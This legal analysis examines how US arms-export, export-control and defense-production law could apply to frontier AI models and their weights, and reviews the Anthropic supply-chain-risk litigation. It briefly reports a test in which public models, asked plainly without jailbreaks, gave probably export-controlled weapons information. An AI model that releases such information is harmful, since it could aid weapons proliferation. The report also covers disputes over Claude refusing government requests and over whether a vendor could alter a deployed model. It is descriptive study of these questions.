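The U.S. Code's *§ 2778. Control of arms exports and imports*, part of the Arms Export Control Act, authorizes the President to control imports and exports of defense articles and services, and to designate which items qualify. The designated items make up the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories, the last for items not listed elsewhere. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls maintains the list and needs the Defense Department's agreement to designate an item. According to a Federal Register rule that removed some items from the list, State tries to list only weapons that are military by nature and other items that give the United States a crucial edge in warfare or intelligence.

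ITAR also controls technical data, which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines to include information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and software directly related to one. The definition excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. ITAR's definition of software includes algorithms, while the EAR's refers to programs, so model weights fit ITAR's definition more easily.

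An exporter checks the Munitions List before the Commerce Control List. Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026) explains that an entry may name an item or cover it as "specially designed" for a listed purpose. Software meets the basic test for "specially designed" if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the function in the entry, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. But it is excluded if the company developed it for both listed and unlisted products, or as general-purpose software for no particular product. The company needs documents from the time of development to prove this.

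If a company isn't sure which department controls its product, it can ask State for a commodity jurisdiction determination. Under eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, officials consider the product's form, function, performance and history, and consult Defense and Commerce. State should give a preliminary response within 10 working days, and if it hasn't decided after 45 days, the company can ask it to speed up the review. But a decision can take far longer. In 2013 State told Defense Distributed, which had posted files for 3D-printed guns, to treat the files as controlled until it had decided, which took about two years.

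### Listing a general-purpose model

The State Department could add frontier models to the U.S. Munitions List by regulation. It doesn't have to invite public comment first, because it treats arms export rules as a foreign affairs function, which is exempt from that requirement. It could describe models by their abilities or name a specific one. Holland & Knight's *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand The U.S. Munitions List And Signal Further Expansion* describes a 2025 rule that added individual aircraft by name, including the F-47 fighter.

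One of two quicker methods is for a State Department official to place an unlisted article in Category XXI until the department amends the appropriate category. The official must consider the article's function and performance, and the controls other countries impose on such items. If no other country treats comparable models as weapons, that would count against a listing but wouldn't rule one out.

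The State Department can also temporarily modify any part of ITAR in the interest of security and foreign policy. It used this power in 2015 to keep certain intelligence software on the list, and the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extends that change to August 2028, 13 years after it began. The government could cite this as a precedent for listing a model immediately. The developer could answer that the 2015 change preserved an existing control, while listing a model would create a new one.

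The main obstacle to a listing is State's policy. A 2025 executive order directed the department to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies. Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026) reports that in October State proposed removing several items and asked the public to identify others that were in normal commercial use or widely available abroad. A model that millions of people use to write emails and check spreadsheets is in commercial use. If a Chinese model with published weights can do the same work, it is also hard to say what advantage the American one gives. Mondaq's summary covers radar altimeters, protective eyewear and parts for submersibles, but no AI models.

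These considerations wouldn't stop a determined administration. The government has treated widely useful software as a weapon before. It kept commercial encryption software on the Munitions List until 1996, even though banks and other businesses needed it.

### Models built for spies and soldiers

A model might also fall under an existing entry. The closest for intelligence work is Category XI(b), the one State has been extending. It covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collects or exploits signals from the electromagnetic spectrum, or analyzes them and produces information. A model trained to sort intercepted radio traffic for an intelligence agency would fit well. The ordinary commercial version probably wouldn't, even if an agency used it to summarize intercepts, because the developer built it as general-purpose software.

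The US Munitions List has no category specifically for hacking tools. Officials could argue that Category XI(b) covers a model built to break into foreign communications for intelligence purposes. Category XIII covers military and intelligence systems for breaking codes. Neither category fits a model like Mythos 5 well, because it finds flaws in many kinds of software.

The law is clearer when a developer adapts a model for a weapon. If engineers train a model to choose targets for a missile, its new weights are software directly related to a defense article, and therefore technical data. National Law Review's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) says AI that identifies targets or guides weapons is unlikely to be separable from the weapon. It also suggests that adapting software for a listed weapon may be enough to bring that software under ITAR, but this understates the exclusions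 for general-purpose and dual-use software. The original model should stay outside ITAR if the developer can show that it built that model for general use.

The military version might remain controlled even if it were sold to civilians. State's October proposal gives the example of a helicopter designed to deliver munitions. The helicopter stays on the list even when its owner uses it only to fight fires, because it still has the design features that made it a weapon. By the same reasoning, a model trained to plan air strikes could stay on the list after a shipping company bought it to plan deliveries.

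A developer can need approval to help foreigners even when its model isn't listed. ITAR also controls defense services, which include helping a foreign person design, make, operate or use a defense article. In a July 2024 Federal Register proposal, State said this definition already covered cyber services that disable or degrade another country's military equipment. It also proposed to control paid assistance with a foreign government's intelligence activities, whether or not a defense article was involved. Under the proposal, a developer would need approval to help a foreign spy agency set up a commercial model for analysis, but not to supply the same agency with ordinary office software.

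### Answers that contain technical data

A general-purpose model can also produce controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law classifies information by its content, so a missile schematic is technical data whether an engineer or a model drew it. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading American developers with the help of a former State Department classification expert. The testers asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one weapons category.

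The tests show that the problem is real but not how serious it is. Nobody built the items to see whether the answers were correct, and the institute has kept the categories secret for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement.

Many of a model's answers will escape control because they repeat a textbook or explain a general principle. But ITAR's public-domain exclusion is narrower than the EAR's exclusion for published information, because it lists particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, rather than covering anything on an open website. Just Security adds that a reply to one user isn't a publication, and that a model may combine scattered public facts into instructions nobody has published. The last point is the most open to dispute. A developer could say that a summary of ten library books contains only public-domain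 information, and the government would have to show that the combination itself revealed something new.

According to Just Security, if a model gives a foreign user an answer containing controlled information, the exporter is most plausibly the company that built and runs the model. That company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so the developer wouldn't automatically be excused if a user tricked the model. Compliance would be difficult because classifying technical information can take an expert hours, while a model has to answer in seconds without reliable information about the user's nationality.

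State could use this theory to demand better filters or to punish particular disclosures. It is a weaker basis for controlling the whole model, much as it was for Commerce in June. For that, officials might turn to the definition of a defense article, which, in the copy on CustomsMobile, includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data". The drafters were thinking of scale models, but an AI model's weights might count as one of the "other items" if the model had been trained on controlled blueprints and users could extract those blueprints. The argument would be much harder to make about a model trained only on public text.

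State had given no authoritative guidance on any of this when Just Security published the article, and none has come to light since.

### What a listing would do to the developer

Suppose State lists a developer's main model. Some of the consequences can be set beside those of a Commerce entry covering the same weights for every destination:

| | Under the EAR | Under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Yearly for makers and exporters, with 60 days' notice before selling control to a foreign buyer |
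| Sale to China | Needs a licence, on terms Commerce chooses | State's policy is to refuse |
| Helping a foreign partner run or retrain the model | Depends mainly on whether controlled technology or software changes hands | Needs an approved agreement |
| Weights inside a foreign product | Often free of control if US controlled content is 25 per cent or less | Weights stay controlled, whatever their share |
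| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value | About $1.27 million or twice the transaction's value |

The developer's foreign staff would be affected first. Under ITAR, giving technical data to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export. There is no exception for object code, so a developer couldn't let foreign researchers open the weights by arguing that weights are object code. Each category on the US Munitions List also covers technical data directly related to its articles. Unpublished details of how the company trained the model could therefore be controlled too, and discussing them with foreign colleagues might require a licence.

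Nationality would also matter more. Commerce looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while ITAR has traditionally counted every country where the person has ever been a citizen. Suppose 50 of a developer's 200 foreign researchers are Chinese citizens, and 10 others gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian. Commerce would treat the 10 as Canadians, but State would normally refuse all 60. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *defense export regulations to be amended* describes a proposal to count only current citizenship and residence, which would help the 10 but not the 50.

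The State Department has a better argument than the Commerce Department for controlling remote access. Commerce must show that the customer receives something controlled, whereas State regulates defense services, which include assistance with the "use" of a defense article. A company that runs a listed model for a foreign customer is arguably providing that assistance. The developer could reply that it uses the model itself and sells only the answers. No court has decided this, but the wording of the definition favours the government.

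State Department licences name particular parties, so they suit a sale to an allied air force better than a chatbot with millions of users. The developer would probably have to close its consumer service abroad. It would also have to block foreign persons in the United States from using the service, which Anthropic couldn't do quickly in June.

Business customers could apply through two kinds of agreement. A technical assistance agreement would let the developer help a German company run or adapt the model. A manufacturing licence agreement would be the closest fit if the German company produced its own versions, though State would have to decide whether training counts as manufacturing. State must approve either agreement before work begins, and the German company would generally need further permission to share technical data with employees from other countries.

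The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) contains an exemption for defense trade with Australia and the United Kingdom. It covers only approved users, and State excludes some technologies, so an AI company's London office couldn't count on receiving the model's weights.

State has a standing policy of denying applications to export to China, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. It can change the list by rule. Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026) notes that State removed Syria on 1 October, so officials now decide Syrian applications case by case.

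Listing a model would also affect companies that build it into their products. Boeing agreed to pay $15 million in 2006 after exporting airliners that contained a small gyroscope chip then on the Munitions List. A carmaker that stored the model's weights in its dashboards would have a similar problem with every car it sold abroad. An app that only sends questions to the developer's servers wouldn't contain the weights, but its foreign users would still need lawful access to the model.

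Foreign buyers may respond by avoiding American parts. After Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the US Munitions List in 1999, a European manufacturer advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, and American makers lost market share, partly because of a slump in the satellite market. A 2013 law allowed most of these satellites to return to the Commerce Department's control. AI developers could lose customers faster, because switching to another model takes much less time than designing a satellite.

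ITAR's civil penalties are higher than the EAR's, but the criminal maximums are the same, at $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. If 200 foreign employees each opened the weights once without approval, the fixed civil penalties could reach about $254 million, compared with nearly $75 million under the EAR. State can also bar a violator from arms exports. Its settlements often require the company to accept an outside compliance officer and audits, as Boeing did in 2024 after foreign employees, some in China, downloaded technical data without permission. Such a settlement would give officials a say in how the developer supervised its staff.

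### The bar on judicial review

Section 2778(h) bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles or services "in regulations issued under this section". A developer therefore couldn't ask a judge to decide that its model gives no critical military advantage, or that State ignored equally good foreign models. In 2021 a federal appeals court read the bar to also cover State's decision to take items off the list.

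The bar on judicial review protects the decision to write an entry on the list more than it protects an official's claim that a particular product falls within one. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), prosecutors relied on an unpublished State Department decision that a certain riflescope was on the list. The appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that the defendant knew he needed a licence, but it also seriously doubted that officials could settle the riflescope's status in secret and without review. Another appeals court overturned two convictions in 2013 because the trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's determinations as final.

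An AI developer's chances in court would therefore depend on how State classified the model. If State published an entry naming the model, subsection (h) would clearly apply. If State wrote to the developer that Category XI(b) covered the model, the developer could argue that State had interpreted a regulation, not designated the model in one. A Category XXI decision would fall in between, because the category is in the regulations but the decision about a particular article may not be.

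Courts are more likely to hear constitutional claims, as the lawsuits over encryption code showed, but those claims can still fail. In *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (Bryson, 1996), importers argued that a ban on Chinese arms violated the statute, the regulations and the Constitution, and they lost on every ground.

### No power to command production

The importers in that case argued that a power to "control" trade in arms didn't include a power to ban it. The court disagreed, so State can close a developer's foreign business completely. But section 2778 doesn't give State anything like the DPA's power to make a company accept an order. A developer that served only Americans, kept foreign staff away from the model and stayed registered would comply fully with ITAR. It could also stop making the model. State couldn't make it retrain the weights, deliver a copy to the Pentagon or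 keep serving a customer.

Officials could still bargain over permission to export. State can attach conditions to its approvals and suspend or revoke them on national security grounds. The Act's stated aims of world peace, security and foreign policy are also broader than Commerce's instruction to control exports only as far as necessary. A developer that wanted to sell to a foreign defence ministry might have to accept inspections, staff screening or a veto over later customers. If officials also demanded that it drop its usage limits for the Pentagon, the developer could raise the same objection as under the EAR. It could also refuse if it could do without foreign business.

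## What could a court review, and what do due process and free speech protect?

A developer that doesn't want to bargain can sue, but what a judge may consider depends on which law the officials used. Congress has exempted Commerce's export work from ordinary judicial review but left many DPA orders subject to it. A company might therefore overturn a mistaken DPA order but have almost no chance against an equally mistaken export control order. It can still bring constitutional claims under all three regimes. Anthropic brought such claims against the Pentagon in 2026 in two lawsuits over a different power, and the courts disagreed about them.

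### Which orders a judge can review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act requires agencies to publish most draft rules and consider public comments. It also lets a person harmed by an agency's action ask a judge to set the action aside as unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". An action is arbitrary if, for example, officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that their own evidence contradicts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, without deferring to the agency.

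| | EAR | DPA | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment before a new rule | Not required | At least 30 days, but an urgent temporary rule can come first | Not required |
| Ordinary review of a decision | Barred | Available against agencies, not against the President | Barred for the designation of an item, arguably available for other decisions |
| Constitutional claims | Available | Available | Available |

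50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts Commerce's export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. The government could have used this exemption against Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer whose lawsuit over the June order relied partly on that Act. But section 4821 doesn't mention the Constitution, and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court said that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims. A company can also contest an export rule when the government tries to punish it for a violation, but few executives would choose that route because they could face up to 20 years in prison.

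The DPA's exemption, 50 U.S.C. 4559, is narrower. It frees regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures and substitutes its own comment period, but that Act's provisions on judicial review still apply. A developer could therefore ask a judge whether the word "conditions" lets officials rewrite its terms of sale, and the judge would have to choose the better reading.

Two Supreme Court decisions limit this advantage. Under *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the President isn't an agency, so an order he signed himself would escape ordinary review. The company could still sue the official who carried it out, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. The law in *Webster*, worded much like the DPA, let the CIA's director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable, and the Court held that this gave judges no standard for reviewing his choice. A judge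 could apply the same reasoning to the DPA, deciding what kinds of order it allows but not whether national defense needed a particular one.

The Administrative Procedure Act's foreign-affairs exemption frees ITAR from the Act's requirements for rulemaking and formal hearings. The State Department also claims in its regulations that its decisions under the Arms Export Control Act are excluded from judicial review. The exemption's text doesn't support that, and a department can't remove a court's jurisdiction by regulation. Congress did put the designation of items beyond review, but a developer could still ask a court to review a refused licence. It should expect a good deal of deference on foreign policy.

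### What is left when ordinary review is barred

A company facing an export order can still ask for ultra vires review, a narrow check on whether officials acted plainly outside their powers. The leading export case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2020, Commerce put Changji Esquel, which spins cotton in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over the alleged forced labour of Uyghurs. The company denied the allegation and argued that the Export Control Reform Act didn't let Commerce use the list against human rights abuses.

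The court said that such a claim can succeed only if three things are true:

- Congress hasn't expressly barred all judicial review.
- The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition that is clear and mandatory.

Changji Esquel failed the third requirement because the Act names the protection of human rights among the aims of foreign policy. The court therefore left the company on the list without deciding whether it had used forced labour. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that this review is narrow, calling it "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

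Under this test, a developer with the better legal argument can still lose. Suppose Commerce again claims that a company exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it over the internet. In an ordinary case, the judge would decide what "export" means, and the older advisory opinions on cloud computing would help the developer. An ultra vires claim would succeed only if the statute clearly forbids Commerce's reading, and it probably doesn't.

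The developer would have a better chance if it could point to an express ban on what the government did. For example, officials may not charge a fee in connection with a licence application, so a demand for a share of revenue would be easier to challenge than the licence requirement itself. The exemption for informational materials might also help, but no court has decided whether a chatbot's answers qualify.

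### When officials must listen to the company

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person, including a company, of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The company must first show that officials have taken something the clause protects. Its equipment, money and existing contracts are property, but a contract or licence it hopes to get is not if officials are free to refuse it.

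Reputation alone isn't a protected interest, but under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company has a protected interest if the government damages its name and also takes away a legal right. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling about Hesai, which the government had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". The label hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts, and the D.C. Circuit held that these two harms together were enough.

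A due process claim is harder to make against an export order than against a DPA order, which can divert the developer's own servers. The Supreme Court said in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to carry on foreign commerce, so the government could argue that a new licence requirement takes nothing the developer owned. The developer could point to its existing contracts with foreign customers and staff, some of whom are in the United States.

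If the company has a protected interest, the court uses the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure officials owe it. The court weighs the importance of that interest, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the value of extra safeguards. It also weighs the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court held that officials could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing.

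The case closest to a developer's position is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects but did not show the company the evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The court ruled that officials should have told the company what they planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply, though they could keep the classified evidence secret. The two sides settled in 2015, and no court ruled that Ralls could keep the wind farms.

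Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* to challenge the June letter, which led the company to withdraw two products within hours. It would have had a good argument about the risk of error, because it disputed technical facts that it could have tested quickly. Giving Anthropic a summary of Amazon's findings and a day to answer would have placed little burden on the government, unless someone was about to exploit the fault.

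Officials could have replied that they can act before holding a hearing when waiting is dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted this in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), where city inspectors wanted to destroy rotten poultry before its owner had a hearing. Officials could also have pointed to the meetings with Anthropic that began three days later. A judge who accepted that there was an emergency would probably have left the letter in force and told Commerce to disclose its unclassified evidence and consider a written reply.

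Even a clear win would have given Anthropic a better procedure, not a right to sell the models. Commerce could have read the company's reply, rejected it and sent the same letter again. But it would have had to justify the second letter in light of that reply, and officials who had misunderstood the fault might have dropped or narrowed the letter.

### Is a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment would protect a developer more than due process would, because it limits what officials may do even after a fair hearing. But the developer must first show that an order restricts expression and not just a product.

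The best-known free speech ruling on export controls, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, binds no court because the appeals court that issued it later withdrew it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules let officials block publication without clear standards or prompt review by a judge. That September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003.

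*Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though a computer can run it. But because code also makes computers perform tasks, the government may restrict it if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary.

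A ban on publishing open weights would most closely resemble these cases. The developer would argue that researchers study weights and learn from them. The government would argue that nobody reads billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and that people download weights mainly to run the model. A licence requirement for copying closed weights to a server in London would be much easier to defend, because the company isn't trying to communicate anything by copying them.

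A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, but judges may not accept that they are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit against its maker, Character Technologies, over a teenager's suicide.

An order to retrain a model might force the developer to express something. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back for more analysis, but the majority said a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. A developer could argue that it does something similar by selecting training examples and writing down the values its model should follow.

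*Moody* leaves the government ample room to contest a developer's free speech claim. The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a person still makes the expressive choice when a company lets an AI system decide what to remove. The government could raise a similar question about an AI developer, whose staff choose how to train a model but don't choose each answer.

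The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Law schools objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members, and Congress threatened their universities' funding unless military recruiters got the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent because it regulated what the schools had to do and left them free to criticize the policy. The government could argue that an order to supply the Pentagon likewise leaves a developer free to criticize the Pentagon's plans.

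A court would probably look at what the retraining was for. If officials wanted a model to stop refusing to plan air strikes, they could describe the refusal as a missing function. Few outsiders would see the model's answers on a classified network or mistake them for the company's opinions. The developer would have a much stronger free speech claim if officials ordered it to make its public chatbot give approved answers on a political question, because they would be dictating a viewpoint. Hegseth's January memorandum against "ideological 'tuning'" concerned the models the Pentagon buys. As a customer, the government has considerable freedom to prefer one product over another. It would have less freedom if it used the DPA to impose the same preference on the version everyone uses.

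### Punishing a company for what it says

If officials punish a developer for something its executives said, the developer can bring a free speech claim without proving that its model is speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use their power over private companies to punish or suppress views they dislike. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because it promoted gun rights. Some NRA-endorsed insurance programmes did break state law, but Vullo still couldn't offer insurers leniency in return for cutting off the NRA.

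A valid DPA or export power is therefore no defence if officials use it to silence a critic. But the developer has to prove that motive, and hard bargaining over contract terms isn't censorship in itself. Even a developer that wins may get an injunction but no money. When NRA v. Vullo returned to the appeals court in 2025, the court ruled that Vullo, a former New York regulator, didn't have to pay damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

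### The supply chain designation in court

Anthropic made both due process and retaliation claims after President Trump and Hegseth cut it off on 27 February. That afternoon's announcements went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Trump's order covered every federal agency, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws:

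- 10 U.S.C. 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

These laws let the government exclude a supplier from government systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Officials can't use the laws to restrict a company's exports or make it produce anything. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the first designation in the federal district court in San Francisco and the second in the D.C. Circuit.

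In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it couldn't do this to a model already on the Pentagon's systems, and the government stopped arguing that it could.

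Lin found that this mistake showed why officials should have heard from Anthropic first. They had labelled the company an adversary and made it ineligible for federal work, which met the stigma-plus test. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake, but it learned the reasons for its designation only through the lawsuit. Lin also saw no urgency. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here".

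For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin relied largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had complained in a memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin didn't accept this, because the Pentagon had worked within the two limits for two years and had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

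Lin also held that Anthropic wasn't an "adversary" under section 3252 and that the designation was arbitrary. The law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she cancelled the designation, made her injunction permanent and refused to suspend it even briefly.

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his legal authority and violated the separation of powers. She relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), where the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds the authority a statute gives him doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, and her retaliation ruling didn't depend on whether training a model is expression.

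The D.C. Circuit sided with the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the military's AI supply during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon then reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

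On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. Claude had already refused some government users' requests. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" as expected.

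Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, he found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic what it was doing and why, and had let the company contest the decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that he excused the lack of an earlier hearing because the need was urgent, with the Iran war beginning within days of the dispute. On speech, he agreed that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the two because, in his view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

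Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts were partly judging different things. After a contract negotiation failed, it was fairly natural for the military to refuse to rely on Claude in its systems. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. That concern doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to drop Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for unrelated work.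 Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those wider measures. The D.C. Circuit's reliance on urgency is less convincing, because Hegseth gave his own department six months to stop using the model.

As of December 2026, Anthropic therefore has a permanent injunction against one designation but remains subject to the other. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's argument that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

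No decision on the rehearing request has been reported. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction. The government had earlier appealed the preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

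### Which reasoning carries over to DPA and export orders

The rulings on what "adversary" and "manipulate" mean interpret procurement law and don't determine what officials may do under the DPA or the export statutes. Lin's finding that the designation was arbitrary would apply only in part. If the Pentagon based a rated order on a similar misunderstanding of how a model works, a judge could set the order aside as arbitrary. If Commerce made that mistake in an "is informed" letter, section 4821 would prevent the judge from reviewing the letter on that ground, and the developer would have to challenge it on due process grounds instead.

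In such a due process case, a developer would cite Lin to show that a short exchange of facts can prevent a serious error, and officials would cite Katsas to show that during a war they may act first and hear the developer afterward. Officials would have a better claim to urgency over a newly discovered fault in a public model than over contract terms they had been negotiating for months.

The rule against retaliating for speech applies to any order, whatever statute officials use. Courts give the government some leeway in responding to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer. Lin held that the government had lost this leeway by going far beyond ending a contract. A DPA or export order is plainly an exercise of government power over a private company, so the argument for leeway would be weaker still.

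The developer's main problem would be proving motive. The two courts read the same public insults and reached opposite conclusions about motive, and a judge would learn much less from an unpublished letter that gives no reasons. Lin allowed Anthropic to rely on its own executives' statements about what officials had said in meetings, because constitutional claims aren't limited to the record the agency compiles. A developer that receives a threat would be wise to write down who made it, when, and what the company had recently said in public.

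## What happens to the company's contracts and property, and who pays?

A developer that obeys a government order may have to break contracts with customers and may lose revenue or control of its property. Even if the order is lawful, the developer needs to know who can sue it and whether the government must pay for its losses.

The Constitution's Contract Clause won't help the company, because it forbids only states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The reference article *Contract Clause* explains that the clause gives no protection from federal interference. Chest of Books' *To What Governments This Clause Applies*, an extract from an old treatise, gives examples of valid federal laws that undid existing contracts, including a bankruptcy act that discharged earlier debts. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple hurt in a train collision had given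 up their claims in return for free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court held that the railroad no longer had to honour theirs.

The Fifth Amendment binds the federal government, but its due process clause rarely stops an economic law that has a rational purpose. A developer therefore has to rely mainly on statutes, the wording of its contracts and the right to compensation when the government takes property.

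### Customers who lose out to a production order

Section 707 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4557), *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, protects a developer from claims by customers whose work it delays to fill a rated order. The section provides that nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. The developer can therefore comply first and challenge the order later. Commerce's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1984), extend the protection to compliance with "an official action".

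Officials often ask for priority without issuing a formal order. Judge Ainsworth (1976), in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, considered whether a company that complies with such a request is still protected. Douglas Aircraft had agreed in the 1960s to build nearly 100 jets for Eastern for about half a billion dollars. It delivered 90 of them an average of 80 days late, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.6 million.

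The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War for its delays. Airliners and military aircraft had the same DO rating, so neither officially had priority. When the Pentagon tried to remove the airliners' rating, the industry objected, and the two sides informally agreed that manufacturers would put particular military orders first. Officials told companies they would receive a formal directive if they resisted. The trial judge allowed the jury to excuse only delays caused by formal ratings and directives.

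The appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Ainsworth held that the DPA's protection from liability and the contract's excusable-delay clause both covered the informal policy, because the government was in fact compelling the companies to comply. He thought a narrower rule would encourage suppliers to delay military orders by insisting on perfect paperwork.

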